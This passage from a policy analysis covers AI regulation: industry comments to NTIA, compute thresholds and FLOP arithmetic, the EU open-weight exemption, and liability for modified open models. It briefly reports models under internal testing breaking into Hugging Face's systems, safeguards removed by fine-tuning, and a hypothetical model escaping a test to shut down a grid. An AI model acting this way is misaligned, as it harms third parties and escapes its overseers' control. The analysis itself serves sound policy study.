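Comments can also influence an agency through the evidence they supply. Researchers have worried about *information capture*, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in comments on American AI policy.

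The University of Washington team searched the government's official journal for terms such as "frontier model" and found 208 results. It kept 40 dockets, the files in which agencies collect comments on a proposed rule or request. All were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They contained 13,698 comments. The team removed 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals, and also dropped near-identical letters from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments.

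A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations and the sentences that contained them. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure that penalises both missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect. They sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and more than half were websites.

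Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals, after the researchers adjusted for comment length and for differences between organisations and dockets. Their results imply that a comment of typical length contains about four citations if it comes from a business, seven if it comes from a trade association, and nine or ten if it comes from a civil society group or university. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

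Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. The researchers had expected them to, because a study of food companies' submissions on public health had found that industry did this more than others. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. Preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities.

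Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for comments alone being a means of information capture. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical literature, they should have cited more of it than other commenters did, but they cited less. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the study's business comments came from companies of every kind. Meta's comment to NTIA runs to 48 pages and has more than 70 footnotes, whereas a business comment of average length in the study has about four citations.

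Citation counts also miss information that only a company has. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were misusing its models, and that it could not have done so if it had published the weights. This was relevant evidence that no university could have supplied or easily checked. A company with a large information advantage may therefore write a persuasive comment with hardly any citations.

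The researchers describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen a government's choices, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. These labels seem to go beyond their data, which do not record which policies a comment supported. A campaign group could, for example, cite twenty sources that all recommend the same law. The researchers argue more convincingly that an industry which calls for evidence-based policy should be expected to supply more evidence. Several of NTIA's commenters, including GitHub and the US Chamber of Commerce, had asked the government to rely on empirical evidence or sound science.

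### Agreement and influence

NTIA adopted marginal risk as its test, which Meta and Microsoft had both recommended. But the Open Source Initiative's summaries show that researchers from Stanford and Princeton had recommended it too, and it was already the main idea in the academic debate. NTIA might have chosen it even if no company had written in. If an agency grants eight of a company's ten requests, and universities also made seven of those eight, only the eighth could be evidence of the company's own influence, and officials may have thought of that one themselves.

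An agency's citation of a company's comment isn't enough to show influence, either. NTIA's footnotes, for example, refer to Hugging Face's comment on the ways that people can share weights, which shows that NTIA read the comment and found a fact useful. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, perhaps to show a court that they had considered them.

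Other research on federal rules is divided on whether business comments have disproportionate influence. Early studies found little sign of it, but later ones, with more data, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, influenced final rules more than others did. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, both of which large companies can afford to produce.

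The best way to detect influence is to compare a draft with the final text and see which changes only one group requested. NTIA's inquiry doesn't allow this, because the agency had not published a draft when the companies commented. California came closer with an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, collected feedback through a form, and included a chapter on the feedback and the resulting changes in the final version that June. On thresholds, the final version falls between Meta's and OpenAI's positions. It treats thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and advises legislators to make sure they can replace both the measure, such as FLOP, and the number.

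Even a comparison of drafts would show only what reached the public file. NTIA said it also consulted widely outside the docket, including at two public events, and that its findings rested "in large part" on all this feedback. Companies can make the same case in meetings, congressional hearings and the press, where Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage. When White House officials telephone Andreessen Horowitz before making a decision, researchers have no docket record of the call.

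Trade associations complicate the count further. According to the AI Alliance's *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment*, the group drafted its own reply, which meant that its founders, Meta and IBM, could make their case twice. When Meta argued against making cloud companies check their customers' identities, it also referred NTIA to an earlier submission by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, but did not cite more research. They suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal arguments. Reading only a company's own comment would therefore miss part of what the company wants.

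A request for comment also lets a company avoid hard choices. Google could recommend a rigorous assessment without saying who should carry it out or what should happen to a model that failed. Companies that write to legislators about a particular bill, as several did about SB 1047, usually have to say which clauses they want changed.

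## Compute thresholds and exemptions for open models

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. In their comments to NTIA, OpenAI preferred to define them by cost, Microsoft preferred to define them by dangerous capabilities, and Meta rejected any fixed threshold. Most lawmakers have instead started with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

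The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can predict how much compute a large model will need before training starts, because it has to reserve thousands of chips for months. Nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders can verify the compute figure. Compute also roughly tracks ability, because models have tended to improve predictably as developers trained them with more of it. But ability is itself an imperfect guide to danger, so compute is an even less direct one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

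### Counting the operations

One multiplication gives a good estimate of the compute behind a language model:

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The six comes from two steps. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text.

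Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later. It has 671 billion parameters but divides most of them into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for any one token. That leaves 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

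C = 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". Llama used nearly four times that amount and DeepSeek-V3 only a third of it, though someone who mistakenly used V3's total parameter count would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ and place it above the threshold. Both models are well below the 10²⁶ threshold that American lawmakers usually choose. The EU rule puts Llama in the stricter class, even though V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, with less than a tenth of the compute.

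Estimating the training compute of Kimi K3, the model that set off the July 2026 dispute, requires the number of parameters it uses for each token and the number of tokens it trained on, not just its total of 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If K3 used the same share of its parameters and trained on twice as many tokens, its training would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and far below the American one.

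Compute can also be converted into cost. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train its model, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million, on slightly different Nvidia chips. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed, the two runs cost about $62 million and $5.6 million, or $16–17 million per 10²⁵ operations in both cases. At those 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $165 million. Hardly any start-up could afford that, but a well-funded one could afford a run of 10²⁵. These figures cover only the training run, not salaries or failed experiments.

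### Where the lines are

| Rule | Compute line | Cost or revenue test | Models that others modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its guidelines | 10²³ for a general-purpose model; 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | None | The modifier takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
| Biden's executive order (2023, rescinded 2025) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | No separate line |
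| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ | Training compute worth more than $100 million | Further training with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million |
| California's SB 53 (in force 2026) | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No separate line; the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model |
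| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | Compute worth more than $100 million | Also covers models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million |

The EU's compute thresholds are flexible. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it does not have systemic risk, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the systemic-risk class if it is capable enough or has enough business users. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the 10²³ FLOP threshold is also only indicative, and applies to models that can generate text, images or video.

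In the United States, cost and revenue tests keep a fixed compute threshold from covering small developers as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047's $100 million cost test was redundant at 2024 prices because a training run of 10²⁶ operations already cost more than that. If prices halved, the same run would cost about $80 million and be exempt.

SB 53 requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates', also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, to address opponents' concerns, legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030. New York later replaced its cost test with California's revenue threshold,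 and Illinois has followed the same general model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make as it implements the law.

California's legislators knew that SB 53's threshold would miss some dangerous models. They wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, but left that problem to later legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA). SB 1047 would have let officials deal with it sooner, because a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex's summary. Under SB 53, the state's technology department can only recommend changes.

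### Small changes to large models

The EU's one-third rule is sensible for ordinary users. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records will use a tiny fraction of the original compute, and it would be unreasonable to hold the hospital responsible for the whole model. But the changes that matter most for safety also use only a tiny fraction of that compute.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with as few as ten examples. If each example has 500 tokens and the user trains on them five times, this takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations for Llama 3.1 405B. The threshold, a third of the model's original training compute, is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 200 million times as much. Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot".

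Lowering the compute threshold for modifiers wouldn't help much, because a criminal who removes a model's safeguards won't file documentation with the European Commission. A law can reduce this danger only through people who comply with it. For an open-weight model, that means the original developer, who could test how the model behaves after its safeguards are removed. American state laws already focus on the original developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties on developers alone, while SB 1047 would have extended them to auditors and companies that supply computing power.

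### What Europe's exemption waives

The best-known open-weight exemption is in the EU AI Act. The Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. A provider is exempt from the first two requirements if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. If it is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there.

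The exemption saves less work than one might expect, because a serious open-weight developer publishes much of the documentation anyway so that people can use the model. The two remaining duties concern training data, the information open-weight developers most often withhold.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separate terms. Meta's small Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, would probably qualify. Muse Spark Open probably would not, because large companies need their own agreement with Meta. Mistral Large 4 is doubtful, since its free terms end when a user starts selling hosting. A developer that wants both the exemption and income from large customers has to choose one.

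The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. Its provider must then produce the documentation, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Act's recitals, an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider, because a transparent model can still present a systemic risk. This distinction is a good one. Publishing the weights can partly replace paperwork, because outsiders can examine the model, but it doesn't make a model that helps someone build a weapon any safer. The duty to protect against theft does fit open models badly, because there is little point in guarding weights that are already online.

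Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold therefore adds more obligations for open-weight developers than for closed ones. Just below it, a developer whose model has a qualifying licence needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Just above it, the developer must also run a safety programme and provide the documentation that closed developers already owe below the threshold.

### The bargain of 2023

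EU negotiators settled these rules in the last weeks of 2023. In June the European Parliament had voted to put duties on all foundation models, including open-source ones. GitHub, Hugging Face and several other open-source organisations responded in July with a joint paper, in which they asked for lighter requirements for open developers. By October the negotiators were moving towards tiers, with the heaviest duties on the most capable models.

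France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for foundation models of any size. In a joint paper that November they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, under which developers would follow codes of conduct and document their models, with no penalties at first. Two start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had been pressing their governments to resist. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, who owned shares in the company. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, wanted lawmakers to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Both companies argued that the rules would burden European developers just as they were trying to catch up with much richer American ones.

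The negotiators reached a deal in December. It did not give the three governments self-regulation, but it set a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which left their companies out of the stricter class. The Commission expected the threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Open-source developers below the threshold got their partial exemption.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably affected the outcome, since their governments held up the whole law over the companies' main complaint. Their influence on any particular clause is harder to establish, because the negotiators were discussing tiers before France and Germany objected, and the open-source organisations had asked for relief four months earlier.

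Aleph Alpha and Mistral were both European and much smaller than OpenAI, but the coalition wasn't really for open weights. Aleph Alpha sold access to its main models and kept the weights private. In February 2024 Mistral launched a closed model, its strongest so far, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This angered members of the European Parliament who had heard the company present itself as an independent European champion. A threshold based on size suited Mistral whether or not it published its weights.

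### The export rule that left open weights free

An American rule from January 2025 went further than Europe's by exempting all models with published weights. The Commerce Department issued the rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but one part required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 close allies. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, since there was no point in restricting them when better models were freely available.

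Officials judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. An American developer would have needed a licence to send a controlled model to a Polish company, because Poland was not one of the 18 allies, but could have published the same model for everyone in Poland, Russia and China without one. Microsoft had warned NTIA that the older export controls created this kind of incentive to publish, though few companies would give away a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid applying for a licence. The rule would have served the reasonable aim of protecting secrets from foreign governments, but it would not have stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model.

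Nvidia criticized the framework, while Anthropic supported it and wanted parts of it tightened. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. Nvidia and Anthropic disagreed about chips, so their positions are weak evidence of how either would respond to a control on model weights.

### Who gains from each trigger

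A legislator can use compute, revenue or capability to decide who is covered, and each choice favours different companies. These criteria also differ in how well they work after three changes in how people build and use models. Distillation lets a developer copy much of a stronger model's skill, better methods make training cheaper, and users can get better answers by letting a model run for longer.

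| Trigger | Developers it favours | Distillation | Cheaper training | More computing at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Efficient ones, and those that build on other companies' models | Misses the teacher's training | Capable models slip under a fixed line | Does not count it |
| Revenue | Start-ups, and laboratories that give models away | Misses a student model from a developer with low sales | Misses more and more capable models | Ignores it |
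| Capability | Those with weaker models, and those with good testing teams | Catches a student that is as able as its teacher | Still works, if somebody runs the tests | Works only if testers spend as much as an attacker would |

Distillation shows why more careful counting can't easily fix a compute threshold. Suppose a laboratory trains a student model on 16 million answers, of 1,000 tokens each, from a teacher with 400 billion active parameters. Producing the answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, or about 1.3 × 10²² operations in total. Adding these to the student's total would use up only about a thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The laboratory's main saving is the teacher's own training run, whose compute does not count towards the student's total. New York's first text addressed this more directly by naming distilled models and giving them their own, much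 lower, cost threshold.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies that are not frontier developers and misses models trained using less compute that are as capable as those it was written for. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and fall below the European threshold in 2028, with the same ability to do harm. Meanwhile, the leading developers keep using more compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported in February 2025 that no known model had passed 10²⁶. By late 2026, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, was putting leading models at around 10²⁷.

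These totals exclude the compute used to run a model. Having DeepSeek-V3 make a hundred attempts at a problem, each a million tokens long, takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is negligible next to training, but it may solve problems that a single short attempt would not. A closed developer can limit how long customers run its models, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it for as long as they choose. A tester who stops after a short attempt will therefore underestimate what a determined user can get an open-weight model to do.

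Revenue is easy to measure, and a revenue threshold spares companies that can't afford the cost of regulation. But revenue has almost nothing to do with danger, since a laboratory that gives away a highly capable model may earn very little from it. The test also offers no relief to open-weight developers with large parent companies, such as Meta and Alibaba, so it rewards being small rather than releasing open weights. Some drafters have tried to close these gaps by using many tests together. The proposed California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act, a ballot measure, lists valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, compute above 10²⁶ and number of staff, and has a separate capability requirement.

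### The fight over 10²⁵

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. It set a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks objected at once, writing that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that the threshold was about 100 times below the compute of the leading models and could give the best-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

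The cost of training supports his argument. At 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁵ operations cost less than $20 million, which a start-up could afford after one good funding round. A lower threshold also adds no burden for Anthropic if its own best models are far above either figure, and it would cover open-weight rivals that a 10²⁶ threshold might miss. But any company that offers such a model in Europe already faces a 10²⁵ threshold, and a low threshold does the most damage to small companies when the duties attached to it are heavy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill in the House, so Anthropic was proposing to cover more developers with lighter duties.

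The FRONTIER Act's sponsors put more weight on who the developer is. The bill's requirements are tiered by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These tiers answer most of Sacks's objection about start-ups, but like any size test, they work poorly when a small laboratory publishes a very capable model.

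### Towards capability thresholds

Support for capability thresholds has grown since 2025 among both open-weight and closed developers, for different reasons. Microsoft had already asked for them in 2024, when Meta was objecting to compute thresholds. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues proposed that developers should decide how openly to release a model based on its assessed risk. They noted that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for "open-weight models" would treat very different models alike. In July 2026, Amodei asked for tests of all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed.

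That August, the federal government adopted a capability trigger in its voluntary framework for testing models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework applies to American closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks. People familiar with the discussions expected it to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. They also worried that developers and officials would interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

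This combination loses much of the benefit of a capability trigger. Two models with equal hacking ability are equally dangerous on the day of release, but the government asks to see only the one that its developer could still withdraw. NTIA's point that closed models give warning of what open ones will soon do is a reason to start with closed models, but only until an open-weight developer takes the lead. The "state-of-the-art" criterion also means that, as the frontier advances, a model that was dangerous enough to review last year drops out of the category even though it is no less dangerous.

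OpenAI has suggested basing safety rules on what models do. Two models it was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and none of SB 53's disclosure duties applied. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed the law, now wants it to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Changing the compute threshold would have made no difference to this incident, because the law lacked a duty that applied before release.

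California may reduce its reliance on thresholds further. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, plus a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The standards would apply to companies of any size, so unless the legislature adds tiers, they could reach the start-ups that SB 53's $500 million threshold exempts from its heavier duties. The cap would be a kind of capability threshold, since it would depend on what a system can do rather than how much compute went into it.

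Compute thresholds will probably stay in these laws anyway, because someone applying a capability threshold must first decide which models to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using both, with compute identifying the models that need closer scrutiny and capability triggering further safeguards. The difficult cases are cheap, distilled open-weight models that never reach the compute threshold and so are never tested. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would catch some of them, but DeepSeek-V3 would still have fallen well below it.

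## Liability for models that others can modify

Under liability law, a developer of any size can have to pay for harm after it happens, even if it falls below the thresholds for duties that apply beforehand. Courts find it hard to assign liability when several people contributed to the harm. This is usually the case with open weights, because one company trains the model, another retrains it, and somebody else uses it.

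### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Under *negligence*, victims have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their losses. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that the judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. A company that takes every such precaution owes nothing, even if somebody gets hurt.

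*Strict liability* makes a company pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. Courts have long applied it to activities such as blasting, which are dangerous even when done carefully. Product liability is often a milder version, in which the victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless.

A *safe harbour* protects a company from a type of liability if the company meets certain conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. The United States has none of these special rules for AI disasters. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* notes that Congress has left such rules to the states.

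### One model, three parties

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. A small security company retrains the model to find flaws in industrial equipment, which also stops it from refusing harmful requests, and posts the new version online. A criminal uses that version to shut down a regional electricity grid for a week, causing $2 billion of damage. The criminal is liable under every rule but has no money, so the victims seek compensation from the developer and the security company.

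For $2 million, the developer could have filtered its training data and tested retrained versions of the model, cutting the chance of such an attack over the next five years from 2% to 1.5%. This would have reduced expected losses by $10 million, so skipping the work was negligent. Withholding the model would have prevented the remaining $30 million in expected losses, but the developer would have given up the $60 million it expected to earn from the release, and users would have lost the model's benefits. Under Hand's formula, publishing was therefore not negligent in itself.

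A developer that did the $2 million of work would therefore owe nothing. The victims could sue the security company for posting a model without refusals, and they might win, but a small company can't pay $2 billion.

Under strict liability the developer would owe the $2 billion even if it had taken precautions. It might still publish, because it would earn $60 million, spend $2 million on them and pay $30 million in damages on average, leaving $28 million. Publishing would lose money on average only if the chance of an attack were above 2.9%.

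The average cost of liability is less reassuring to a developer that one large claim could bankrupt. If victims lose $2 billion and the developer has only $500 million in assets, they can recover at most a quarter of their losses. The developer also has less reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

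Suppose the developer had kept the weights and let the security company retrain the model through an API. The developer could have inspected the training examples, noticed the attack and closed the account. Closing a suspicious account takes almost no effort, so a court could easily find the developer negligent for not doing so. The developer's logs would also help the victims prove their case. An open-weight developer has no such logs, and the court can judge it only on what it did before release.

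| Rule | Who pays, besides the criminal, if the weights are public | If the model is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer, if it skipped a reasonable precaution; the security company, if it was careless | The same, but the developer must also respond reasonably to misuse it can see |
| Strict liability for the original developer | The developer | The developer |
| Product liability | Whoever is responsible for the defect; the security company may count as the maker of a new product | More often the developer, which still runs the model |
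| Modifiers count as developers | The security company | Probably the security company, though the developer may answer for its own service |
| Safe harbour for the original developer | The security company, as far as it can; victims bear the rest | The same |

Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, has written a draft federal statute under which whoever fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version. This rule suits the original developers of both open-weight and closed models. It is reasonable when the fine-tuning caused the danger, but less so when the fine-tuning only exposed a skill that the original developer had put in the model.

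### Knowledge and control

Many defenders of open release want liability to depend on what each person knew and could have prevented. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should reflect "actual knowledge and control", and that developers should not have to police everything others do with their work. He doesn't think open projects should be exempt from all regulation. One of his examples is a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to ask users their age. Apple and Microsoft can easily do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. Legislators responded with a revision that exempts anyone who distributes a system under a licence that allows copying, redistribution and modification.

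In the electricity case, this principle would hold the security company responsible, because it knew it had removed the refusals. The original developer had never heard of the criminal and could not have stopped the attack. Martin Ebers, a law professor, makes a similar argument against New York's RAISE Act. He thinks that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply or insure against it best, and that developers can only partly predict what happens downstream.

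Open-weight developers also have an economic argument. A closed developer can add the cost of liability to its prices, but an open-weight developer gives most of the benefit away. Suppose a 4% chance of an attack made the expected loss from a release $80 million, while the developer earned $60 million and users gained $200 million. The release would do more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would cancel it because the expected loss exceeds its earnings. This is probably the best reason to treat open weights differently, at least when the possible harm is moderate.

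Supporters of developer liability reply that the developer chose to give up control. It knows that people will retrain its model and that some will remove the refusals, and it can predict that somebody will try to misuse the model, even if it can't predict who. Removing the refusals can take only minutes, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. When Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, it answered.

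A rule based only on control would also reward developers for giving it up. A closed developer that monitored its customers badly would be liable, while one that made monitoring impossible by releasing its weights would not. A rule based on knowledge would tend to make the original developer liable, because that developer usually knows far more about the model than anyone who retrains it. In a model bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, describes frontier developers as having "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

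The victims who lost electricity didn't choose to publish or use the model, and if the law exempts the only solvent company involved, they bear the loss. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes holding developers liable even if nobody can prove that a specific dangerous capability was foreseeable, because developers best understand the risks.

Slater's principle and this reply are compatible under negligence. An open-weight developer can test retrained versions of its model before release, so a court that expects such tests expects something within the developer's knowledge and control. The remaining disagreement is over who should pay when the developer did everything reasonable and the attack happened anyway.

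### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template bill for state legislators, would make the original developer pay, but only for catastrophes. These include at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill treats frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, which the institute's summary describes as a significant hurdle in product liability cases.

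One clause makes a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of that model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and the developers can then divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm.

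In the electricity case, the original developer would pay, while the security company would owe nothing under the bill because it is not a frontier developer. Victims could still sue the security company under ordinary law. The exemption seems generous to a company that removed the safeguards and posted the result publicly, though it would also protect the many businesses that adapt models harmlessly.

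The bill is harsher on open weights in only some respects. Its general rule for frontier models has no five-year limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. Its definition of a frontier developer also requires a training run above a suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of that. If a criminal used a similar model from a developer that had never trained a larger one, the bill would not help the victims.

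### The SAFE AI Act's liability clause

Liability became more urgent in Congress after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan presented a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 proposal, the *AI LEAD Act*, has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers, the businesses that put models to use. It would also require foreign AI providers to register, which matters because victims may have nobody to sue in the United States when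 a Chinese developer publishes a model.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, covers much more than liability. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promised civil penalties for violations but did not mention compensation for victims. The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act's liability regime as ambitious and says it would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties".

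A rule in those words fits accidents better than crimes. In the electricity case, the model did what its user wanted, so a court might not call its action unintended. If instead the security company had been testing its version when the model escaped the test and shut down the grid by itself, the action would be unintended, but someone would still have to decide whose model it was. If a retrained copy still counts as the original developer's model, that developer would be liable for versions it had never seen. Publishing weights would add much less liability if the copy counted as the security company's model.

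Critics fear such rules would end open release. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might not work anyway. Reason had made the same objection to SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, arguing that developers liable for other people's harmful modifications would keep their models closed.

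The objection is strong for a developer that earns little from its releases and can't get insurance, especially if its liability never expires. It is weaker for a company like Meta, which can afford to test retrained versions and pay for some accidents. Congress could also limit liability to harms that the original developer could have foreseen, or to a fixed number of years, as the Future of Life Institute proposes for open weights. Some developers would still withhold their most dangerous models under these limits, which is one purpose of a liability rule.

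### Two kinds of safe harbour

The proposed safe harbours differ in what they protect companies from. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes one for open weights that would protect companies only from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Leading laboratories want that protection so they can work together against security threats, including distillation. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

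This bargain is clever because it gives closed developers something they have asked for and makes them supply the American open models that Washington says it wants. It would not protect a developer sued over a blackout, although passing an independent evaluation would be useful evidence of reasonable care. If Congress also adopted strict liability for modified models, every scheduled release would bring a new risk of lawsuits, and laboratories might decide that the antitrust protection wasn't worth that risk.

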